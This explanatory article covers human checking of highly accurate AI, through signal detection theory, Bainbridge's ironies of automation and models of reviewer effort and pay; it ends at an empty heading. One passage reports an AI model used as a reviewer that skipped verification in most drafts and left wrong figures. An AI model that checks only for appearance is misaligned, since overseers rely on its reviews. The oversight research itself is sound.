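# Rare errors and human checking of highly accurate AI

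## What it means to check a system that is almost always right

Human checking of AI output means that a person reviews what an AI system has produced, and can stop or change it, before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious spots, a translator goes through a machine translation line by line, or a programmer approves code that a language model wrote. Lawmakers and companies both rely on this practice. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight as a main safeguard, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the 86 deployed AI systems they studied rely primarily on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

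Having a person review an AI system's output does not by itself make anything safer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effectiveness depends largely on whether people reliably detect the system's errors.

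Someone who reviews near-perfect AI, meaning a system that is right in more than 99% of cases, spends almost all of the working day confirming correct work while staying ready for a mistake that may turn up once in several hundred cases.

### Four possible outcomes

When a reviewer checks an output, there are four possible outcomes, because the AI is either right or wrong and the reviewer either accepts or objects.

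| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **AI is wrong** | Miss (the error escapes) | Hit |

Researchers who study AI advice use different names for the same four cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct acceptance "correct adherence", a miss "detrimental adherence", a hit a "corrective override" and a false alarm a "detrimental override". Other researchers call accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance", as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them.

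Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, wrongly in 20.8% and rightly in 9.7%. Their override precision, the share of overrides that were justified, was therefore a little under a third. Since the AI was wrong in 25% of trials, they caught about 39% of its errors (9.7 out of 25). Judging a reviewer takes both figures, because someone who objects to everything catches every error but is useless, and someone who makes one correct objection a year has perfect override precision but misses nearly every error.

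A reviewer who catches an error may still fail to correct it, for example by rightly objecting to a sentence in a translation and then replacing it with a worse one.

### Rare targets and rare AI errors

When a person checks an AI, both the thing they are looking for and the AI's errors can be rare, and the two are easy to confuse. In an invented example, 10,000 people come for cancer screening and 50 of them have cancer. The target prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the person checking is looking for, here 0.5%. Software sorts the scans first. It finds 40 of the cancers, misses 10, and flags 90 healthy people by mistake. It is wrong 100 times in 10,000, so the AI error prevalence is 1%, and its maker can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

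A radiologist who reads all the scans for cancer has 50 cancers to find. If her job is instead to find the software's mistakes, she has 100 to find, and most of them are scans of healthy people that the software flagged. If she sees only the 9,870 scans that the software cleared, she has 10 cancers to find. That is about one in a thousand, a fifth of the rate among all the scans. The software can improve without any change in how common the disease is.

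A person checking an AI's translation or code is usually looking only for the AI's errors, not for a separate target such as a tumour, so the prevalence of targets is the same as the prevalence of errors. Many experiments on rare targets involve people searching for something like a weapon in a bag, with no AI present. Their results are relevant to AI review only if looking for an AI's error is enough like looking for a weapon.

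### The claim and its four links

The worry about near-perfect AI is a chain of four statements:

- As an AI improves, its errors become rarer.
- People miss a larger share of their targets when the targets are rare.
- People check an aid less closely once it has proved reliable.
- The errors that a very good AI still makes are harder to see.

If all these statements are true, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as its accuracy approaches 100%. But some are better supported than others, and any one of them could be false even if the rest are true.

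As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists know this low-prevalence effect from laboratory searches, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it again among people labelling images. If checking AI output resembles those searches, reviewers should miss a larger share of an AI's errors as it improves.

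It is harder to establish whether reliability by itself leads people to check less. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students, and its results are consistent with the idea. Students who had repeatedly encountered AI-invented court citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who had never encountered one rated theirs at 2.8. But these are self-reports, and the causation could run the other way, since students who check more citations will also find more fake ones.

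The most suggestive evidence that the remaining errors are harder to see comes from AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out a task over many steps on their own. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 recorded runs and used labels that marked each step of the software-engineering and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect. In 84.1% of the failed runs of those two kinds, the last step looked correct on its own, so anyone who checked only the end of the run would have seen nothing wrong. In user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed small but consequential errors even when they had a full list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect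 on their accuracy.

Both studies show that some AI errors are hard to spot, but neither compares the errors of a weaker system with those of a stronger one, which is needed to support the statement. Obvious mistakes may disappear first because developers notice them too, but a very good system could still make a few.

### A falling share and a falling number

The claim is about the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the number they miss can fall even as that share falls. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in some body of work and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 remain. A better AI makes 10 errors in the same work, and its reviewers, who have grown used to finding nothing, catch only 40%, so 6 remain.

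In general,

escaped errors = errors the AI makes × share the reviewers miss.

More errors escape only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. In the example, reviewers start by missing 20%, and that share can grow at most fivefold, to 100%. So once the AI makes fewer than 20 errors instead of 100, fewer errors escape than before, even if the reviewers stop reading altogether. A smaller improvement can let more errors through. If the AI goes from 100 errors to 50 and the share caught drops from 80% to 40%, 30 errors escape instead of 20. Escaped errors also increase with the amount of work, so an organisation that trusts the better AI enough to give it ten times as many cases will have 60 escaped errors instead of 6.

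In the original example, the review's yield does fall sharply, from 80 errors removed to 4 for the same hours of reading. If the reviewers also spoil five correct outputs, the review has made the work worse, at least when all mistakes are equally serious. Often they are not, and a great deal of reading may be justified to catch four wrong drug doses but not four misplaced commas.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

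The idea that better automation can leave people with a harder job is much older than today's AI. The classic statement of it is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony of this kind as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

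Her argument begins with the designer, who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skills and detailed knowledge of what the plant is doing. Both fade in someone who only watches, even though handling a failure takes more skill than usual.

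Bainbridge, drawing on Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Having them keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also did not favour making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

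Bainbridge called a further irony more serious. The plant installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether it is working well. If a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far to trust that assessment. Automation may also hide its own failures, because a controller can go on compensating for a developing fault and keep the readings normal until the fault is out of control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training.

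For someone who reviews finished AI output, the part about watching matters most. It contains early versions of two links in the chain: people check reliable equipment less, and its failures can be hard to see. The part about taking over a running process applies less directly, although reviewers' skills can fade too. Mitchell and colleagues extend both parts to AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve request after request stop paying attention to what they approve, and they argue that using agents erodes the skills that oversight requires.

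Bainbridge's argument may not fully apply to checking highly accurate AI. Her operator watches instruments on which almost nothing happens and may have seconds to react, while a translator reads a new text each time and can often spend an hour on it. Bainbridge herself remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her paper offers a well-argued hypothesis about how checking changes as a machine goes from fairly reliable to almost perfect, but it also contains no measurements of this change. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which gathers other people's findings, contains none either.

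### What "99% accurate" is a percentage of

An accuracy figure means little unless we know whether it refers to single steps or whole tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of finishing a task without an error falls below 50% at 69 steps and to about 37% (0.99^100) at 100 steps. To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks without an error, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the general formula, p^t for t steps at accuracy p, and also shows the benefit of improvement, since a small gain in already high accuracy lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that is right on 99.9% of its steps has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without an error.

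The unit also changes the reviewer's job. A reviewer who checks the 99% agent step by step sees an error about once in 100 steps. If the reviewer signs off whole 100-step tasks instead, nearly two in three contain a flaw, but it may be in only one of the 100 steps. The most useful unit is therefore the case the reviewer must approve or reject, and near-perfect AI is AI that is right in more than 99% of those cases.

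In practice, errors are not independent. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. When errors cluster like this, the same number of wrong steps spoils fewer tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated business software. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains, compared with the 41% expected for those chains if errors were independent. Part of the gap arises because the grading does not recheck every intermediate step.

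Researchers have not settled how the risk of failure changes over a long task. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that the risk stays constant, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success (90% becomes 81%). He has since concluded that this is probably wrong and that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results pooled across many tasks cannot show such a decline. Agents tend to fail early on hard tasks, so the tasks still running are mostly easy ones, and the overall failure rate falls even if the risk within each task stays the same. The 37% is best treated as a baseline rather than a forecast.

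Even with the right unit, an average can combine very different groups of cases. The 74% that Wan and colleagues report comes from nine simulated environments. The models passed only 4.2% and 17.9% of the time in two of them, so they passed about 92% of the time in the other seven. Similarly, the invented cancer software is 99% accurate overall but wrong about 90 of the 130 people it flags. An organisation also can't tell from overall accuracy how much checking it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. If reviewers know where an AI is weak, they can spend their time on cases in which errors are common. This largely removes the problem of rare targets for those cases, but not for the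 errors scattered through the rest.

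## What signal detection theory predicts when errors are rare

According to signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, even a perfectly attentive reviewer should often catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as they become rarer. Missing most of the errors therefore does not necessarily mean that a reviewer was careless. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight, treating monitoring as a signal detection task in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong with an AI system.

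### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory represents a reader's suspicion of an AI's output as a single number. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but a correct output can still seem more suspicious than a wrong one. In the simplest version, the equal-variance model, suspicion follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) for correct outputs and another for wrong outputs, and the two curves have the same width and partly overlap.

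Two quantities then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess, while at d′ = 4 they barely overlap. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a positive c is conservative and wants strong evidence before objecting.

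Neither quantity is directly visible, but both follow from the hit rate H (the share of errors caught) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of correct outputs objected to). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has d′ = 2 and c = 0.

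Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that, at a given d′, a reviewer can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. The reviewer largely chooses the criterion. Sensitivity depends on the difficulty of the material and the reviewer's attention and motivation, according to Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*.

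A reviewer's overall accuracy mixes the two quantities. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can hide, using AI models as the reviewers. The five models caught at least 99% of planted errors on average, but the one most prone to rejecting answers also rejected between 58% and 96% of correct ones, depending on how detailed an account of the work came with each answer.

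### The criterion that minimises mistakes

Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Let p be the AI error prevalence. At any level of suspicion x, the reviewer should object if the output is more likely to be wrong than right. That depends on how common errors are and on how much more often wrong outputs arouse that much suspicion than correct ones do. In the equal-variance model this second factor, the likelihood ratio, is e^(d′x). The reviewer should therefore object when

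p × e^(d′x) > 1 − p.

Taking logarithms gives the best criterion, which Maniscalco and colleagues also state:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half the outputs are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is at the midpoint. As errors become rarer, (1 − p)/p grows and the best criterion becomes more conservative. At p = 1%, the evidence in an output has to favour "wrong" by more than 99 to 1 before an objection is more likely than not to be justified.

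The table gives the results for an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2. In the last two columns, the reviewer treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| AI error prevalence | Errors caught, equal costs | Correct outputs objected to, equal costs | Errors caught, miss 100 times as costly | Correct outputs objected to, miss 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | over 99.9% | 90% |
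| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 99% | 58% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 44% | 1.6% |

If misses and false alarms matter equally, the share of errors caught falls from 84% to about 10% and then to under 1% as errors become rarer, even though the reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and concentration stay the same. A high miss rate may therefore result from a reviewer deciding as they should under these conditions, rather than from a lapse.

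In 10,000 outputs, this reviewer misses about 540 errors when the AI is 90% accurate and about 90 when it is 99% accurate, but at 99% the review contributes almost nothing. The reviewer removes about 10 of the 100 errors and wrongly objects to about 5 correct outputs, so even an optimal review only reduces the number of mistakes from 100 to 95. At 99.9% accuracy, the same reviewer would catch one error in roughly 140,000 outputs, and the results would be very hard to distinguish from those of someone who approved everything unread.

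At 1% prevalence and equal costs, raising an ideal reviewer's sensitivity (d′) from 3 to 4 increases the share of errors they catch from 49% to 80%. The reviewer's criterion is a logarithm that depends on prevalence, divided by d′, so the better they can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, the less they have to rely on how common errors are.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

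"Ideal" always means ideal for a particular goal, as Maniscalco and colleagues stress, and few organisations would regard an unnecessary query as equal to a wrong drug dose. If a miss costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, the best criterion becomes

c = {ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln(C_M/C_F)} / d′.

The reviewer should object whenever the probability that the output is wrong exceeds C_F/(C_F + C_M). If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, which is also the probability that an output from a 99% accurate AI is wrong before anyone reviews it. The severity of a miss then almost exactly offsets the rarity of errors, so the criterion returns to the midpoint and the ideal reviewer again catches about 84% of errors.

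The checker also objects to about 16% of correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the checker catches 84 errors but raises some 1,580 false alarms, so only one objection in twenty is justified. Low override precision, like a high miss rate, can result from sensible choices.

If a miss remains 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal checker will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI becomes more accurate. When accuracy rises to 99.9%, that share falls from 84% to 44%. To keep it at 84%, a miss would have to become about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

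The best criterion also depends on what the AI has just reported. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain that someone helped by an alarm system should need less evidence of a problem when the alarm sounds and more when it doesn't. The invented cancer software from the previous section is wrong about 90 of the 130 people it flags but only 10 of the 9,870 it clears. An ideal radiologist with d′ = 2 who considered false alarms and missed cancers equally bad would catch about 92% of the wrong flags but under 1% of the cancers the software missed. She would also dismiss about 11 of the 40 cancers it had correctly flagged, which is a good reason not to give the two mistakes equal weight in a clinic.

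### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Real reviewers may not use the ideal criterion. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors and objects to 5% of the correct outputs. Most people would call this reviewer competent.

| | Outputs | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is wrong** | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| **AI is right** | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

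The reviewer makes 565 objections, of which 70 are justified, so override precision is about 12%. If every justified objection fixes an error and every unjustified one turns a correct output into a wrong one, the review removes 70 of the original 100 errors and adds 495 new ones, raising the total to 525.

This reviewer has reasonable judgement. The formulas for d′ and c give a sensitivity of about 2.2, slightly better than the ideal reviewer in the first table, and a mildly conservative criterion of 0.56. That criterion would minimise mistakes if about 23% of the outputs were wrong. With the same sensitivity and the criterion that minimises mistakes at 1% prevalence, the reviewer would catch only 15 errors and raise about 7 false alarms, making 92 mistakes in total. The reviewer's actual criterion is the best one for 1% prevalence if a miss is about 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

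### The break-even condition

Under the same pessimistic assumption, review reduces the number of errors only if it removes more than it adds. It removes a share pH of all outputs from the pile of errors and adds a share (1 − p)F, so the condition is

H/F > (1 − p)/p.

For the reviewer in the example, H/F is 14. At 1% prevalence the right-hand side is 99, so the review does harm. It would break even if the AI were wrong in about 6.7% of cases. To break even at 1% prevalence while still catching 70% of errors, the reviewer could object to no more than 0.7% of correct outputs. At 0.1% prevalence, the limit would be 0.07%. The condition holds exactly when override precision, the share of overrides that fall on actual errors, is above one half.

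The suspicious AI reviewer that Chen and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 58%. Even if it caught every error, its objections would be harmful unless more than 37% of the work was wrong, which is far above the error rate of a highly accurate AI.

A fuller condition includes the costs of each kind of mistake and the cost k of reviewing one output. Review is worthwhile if

p × H × C_M > (1 − p) × F × C_F + k.

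Suppose the example reviewer takes one minute per output, and each unjustified objection wastes ten minutes of a colleague's time but does no other harm. Reviewing 10,000 outputs then takes 14,950 minutes in total and catches 70 errors. This is worthwhile if an escaped error would do more than about three and a half hours' worth of damage. If the AI improves to 99.9% accuracy and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the work takes almost as long but catches 7 errors, so an escaped error would have to do nearly 36 hours' worth of damage to justify the review.

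*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for software that reads figures from documents. Suppose the software is right with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c (not the criterion c), and a reviewed figure is still wrong with probability r_H. Review is then worthwhile only if q < 1 − r_H − c/L. The rule is convenient because an organisation can estimate r_H by auditing reviewed work, without separating the errors reviewers miss from those they introduce. But r_H depends on how many errors the software made, so an estimate made with one AI cannot simply be reused for a more accurate one.

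Even for a reviewer who catches every error, reading time can determine whether checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which a full check of an AI-written brief counted as 27 minutes and an escaped error as a loss of 600 minutes, so a full check saved time on average only if the stated error rate exceeded 4.5%. At an error rate of 1%, an escaped error would have to waste 45 hours for a full check to break even. The reviewer, an AI model, checked either everything or nothing in almost every review, and switched between the two close to the break-even point. This does not show that people would do the same.

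### When an objection only starts a second look

The jump from 100 errors to 525 depends on the assumption that every false alarm spoils a correct output. In practice, a translator may replace a correct sentence with another correct one, and a programmer may ask a question, get an answer and approve the code. If only a share s of false alarms spoils a correct output, the condition becomes H/F > s(1 − p)/p. The example reviewer then improves the work as long as that share is below about 14%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) takes the opposite extreme, with equations in which false positives arise only in cases that the system accepts without human review. If reviewers never add errors, the only drawback of using them is the cost of their time.

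A second reviewer can help a great deal. Suppose a colleague with the same 70% and 5% rates judges the 565 disputed outputs independently and has the final word. She confirms 49 of the 70 justified objections and about 25 of the 495 unjustified ones. That leaves 51 original errors and 25 new ones, a total of 76 instead of 525. She succeeds because errors make up 12% of the outputs she sees, so a hit rate 14 times the false-alarm rate is more than enough for her to correct more errors than she introduces.

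*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about rare diseases. Neither a doctor nor an AI alone may be certain enough to start treatment, but together they can be if their evidence is independent. Much of the benefit disappears if the same things mislead both of them.

A second look at disputed outputs also can't recover an error that the first reviewer accepted. In the example, the second reviewer reduces the number of errors caught from 70 to 49. Having several people read everything and vote doesn't reliably help either. If each of three independent reviewers catches 40% of errors, a majority of them catches only 35%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found the same pattern. When targets made up 10% of the images, individuals missed more than half of them, and the pooled judgements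 missed an even larger share. A second look is more useful if it makes the first reviewer willing to object on weaker evidence, since a false alarm then wastes a few minutes instead of spoiling an output.

### When effort and errors vary

The calculations so far hold d′ constant, but a reviewer can raise it by reading more carefully and will lower it by skimming. At 1% prevalence, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer using the ideal threshold catches 10% of errors when d′ is 2 and 1% when it is 1.5. A reviewer who can run a decisive test on each output, such as looking up a quoted court case, may have a d′ so high that rarity hardly matters. The percentages in the first table therefore illustrate one level of sensitivity and are not forecasts for a particular job.

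The model also assumes that the evidence follows bell curves. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies the equal-variance model to people who review social media posts, warns that the model gives wrong estimates of reviewers' thresholds when the evidence has three peaks instead of two. AI errors could easily fall into separate clusters like this. If half of them were unmistakable and the other half looked exactly like correct work, an ideal reviewer who weighed misses and false alarms equally would catch half the errors whether prevalence was 1% or 0.1%.

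A weaker version of the main prediction holds whatever the shape of the curves. If errors become rarer while the quality of the evidence and the consequences of each decision stay the same, an ideal reviewer needs stronger evidence before objecting, and so catches either the same share of errors or a smaller one. Whether that share falls steeply depends on how many errors produce ambiguous evidence.

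More serious errors call for a looser criterion, even within the same piece of work. A reviewer of medical instructions should query a dose on slight suspicion, but a comma only when nearly certain it is wrong. The reviewer's average hit rate can then look poor even though they catch most of the dangerous errors, and the break-even condition has to weight each kind of error by its seriousness.

The ideal reviewer also knows the AI's error rate and the consequences of each mistake, but real people often don't. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adjust their criterion to payoffs. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes an account in which people choose poor criteria because they misjudge the base rate, the payoffs or how similar targets are to non-targets. Still, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found in *The role of feedback in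 the low-prevalence effect* that people shift their criterion in the predicted direction when targets become rare.

Reviewers who estimate an AI's error rate from the errors they catch could badly underestimate it. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the ideal reviewer with d′ = 2 and equal costs finds only about one error per thousand outputs. A reviewer who took that as the true error rate would adopt the criterion for 0.1% prevalence, catch fewer than one error in a hundred, and conclude that the AI was even more accurate.

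## Models of effort, pay and skill when AI rarely fails

Reviewers can better tell wrong outputs from right ones when they read closely, which takes time and effort. Researchers have modelled how much checking is worthwhile when a system is reliable, what it costs to get someone to do it, and what happens to skills that people seldom need.

### How often to look at a reliable system

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself prove that the person monitoring was complacent. Someone who monitors several instruments can't look at all of them at once, and should look at each one only as often as its failure rate and the harm from missing a failure justify. Even someone who follows the best schedule will miss some failures between looks. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than that schedule requires.

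A simple inspection model shows how the best checking interval depends on the failure rate. Suppose each look costs $1 of the monitor's time, an unnoticed fault costs $50 an hour, and the machine fails once in 100 hours. Looking every T hours costs 1/T dollars an hour for the looks and 0.01 × 50 × T/2 for the faults, because a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total is lowest when T is 2 hours. If the machine fails only once in 10,000 hours, the best interval is 20 hours. If an experimenter counted every fault not noticed within an hour as a miss, the monitor would appear to catch half the faults of the first machine and one in twenty of the second, despite checking each machine at the best interval.

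A person who reviews finished AI output has a slightly different choice, namely how long to spend on each piece. *Counting the Bandages* treats this as a search. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Repairing an error takes r minutes, while an escaped error costs L minutes later. With an AI error rate of p, another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

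p × e^(−V/κ) > κ/(L − r).

The left-hand side is the probability that the draft still contains an undiscovered error. The reviewer should check until this probability falls to κ/(L − r), and should not check at all if p is already lower. With the paper's example values (κ = 5, r = 10, L = 600), the threshold is about 0.85%.

| AI error rate | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors that escape in 10,000 drafts |
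|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

As the AI improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, this reviewer catches a much smaller share of its errors, and the number that escape stays the same. The only benefit of the better AI is saved time. The number stays exactly the same because the model assumes that the reviewer can never finish searching. If a draft contains nine figures and the reviewer can look up all nine, a full check leaves no errors to find.

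The model also shows how much time a reviewer loses by checking too little. Suppose the AI's true error rate is above 8.5% and a reviewer believes it is ten times lower. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the extra errors that get through. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

An experiment in the same paper tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the reviewer knew it, it missed no errors. When its instructions gave an error rate of 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 drafts and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the 40. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference.

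An organisation therefore needs a good estimate of the error rate before it can safely reduce checking, and getting that estimate requires a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold, it would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

So far, the reviewer has borne the full cost of an escaped error. Usually the employer or a customer bears it, while the reviewer bears the effort of checking, which the employer can't easily observe. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model this conflict. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, which costs them c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so its accuracy is

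1 − p(1 − q(e)) = (1 − p) + p·q(e).

If an AI makes an error with probability p, its output is correct with probability 1 − p without review. A reviewer who exerts effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), which raises the probability of a correct output by p·q(e). This gain can't exceed p, so it shrinks toward zero as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. If the employer pays a bonus B for every correct output, checking increases the reviewer's expected pay by only B·p·q(e) per output.

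Suppose a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at $2 and catches 80% of errors, and that no errors are corrected if the reviewer doesn't read the output. The reviewer will check only if B × 0.8p is at least $2.

| AI error rate | Accuracy added by checking | Bonus needed per correct output | Employer's payment per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 percentage points | $25 | about $306 |
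| 1% | 0.8 points | $250 | about $31,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | $2,500 | about $3.1 million |

At an error rate of 1%, catching an error takes only $250 worth of effort. The employer pays more than a hundred times that amount because it also pays the bonus for all the outputs that the AI got right without help.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper of that name. Yin and colleagues generalise it, proving that if pay increases linearly with the number of correct outputs and reviewers are risk-neutral, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to sustain a given level of effort. Their second theorem covers any payment rule based only on which outputs turn out to be correct, including random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. Pay must still grow without limit as errors become rarer, but the proven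 lower bound grows much more slowly. For risk-neutral reviewers, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it rises by half between 99% and 99.9% accuracy.

The second theorem appears to require that the payment rule stay fixed while the AI improves. An employer can avoid the steep rise in pay by judging reviewers over longer runs as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer receives a prize only if all 100 outputs in a run are correct after review. At an error rate of 1%, someone who reads nothing wins 37% of the time and someone who checks everything wins 82% of the time. A prize of about $442 is enough to justify $200 worth of effort, and costs the employer about $3.62 per output. At an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 outputs and a prize of about $4,435 give almost the same cost per output. But the employer must find out whether every output was correct, and a reviewer who checks everything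 has an 18% chance of earning nothing for $2,000 worth of work.

Yin and colleagues propose instead that the employer secretly replace a small share of AI outputs with known errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of outputs contain such an error, a $50 bonus makes the $2 check worthwhile however accurate the AI is, at an average cost of $2 per output. This works only if the employer knows the right answers, the planted errors require the same kind of checking as real ones, and reviewers can't tell them apart without doing that checking. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues use real survey and protein data but assume how workers respond to pay.

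Employers may also have to pay more for careful work for reasons that have little to do with rare errors. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes merely acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work costs a worker $10 in effort and always succeeds, while careless work costs $6 and succeeds 90% of the time. The employer must pay at least $40 for each success to make the extra $4 of effort worthwhile. If AI reduces the two costs to $9 and $3, the required payment rises to $60. An employer may then prefer to pay less and accept careless work, even when careful work would create more value overall.

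### When a weaker AI is the better choice

According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon's paradox can lead an organisation to delay adopting better AI, to rely on the AI alone and accept its occasional failures, or to choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Choosing a weaker AI can make sense when pay is fixed. If the reviewer in the example receives $100 for each correct output, checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong at least 2.5% of the time. The reviewer therefore checks an AI with a 3% error rate, which leaves 0.6% of outputs wrong, but doesn't check one with a 1% error rate, which leaves 1% wrong. The weaker AI leads to better final work at nearly the same cost. But an AI with a 0.5% error rate does better than both even unchecked, so choosing a weaker AI improves the final work only over a limited range of error rates.

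Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion in 2020. In their model, an organisation assigns a decision either to a person or to an AI, and the person must make an effort to learn which option is best. A person who expects the AI to decide has little reason to investigate, so if the person's effort is valuable enough, the organisation may do better to invest less in the AI's reliability. Fahn and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between having AI decisions that match the organisation's goals and preserving human initiative. The model of Athey, Bryan and Gans is about who makes a decision, so it supports the case for weaker AI in review only by analogy.

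The Wharton summary also suggests an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers can concentrate on cases where errors are common enough to make checking worth the effort.

### Professional duty and liability

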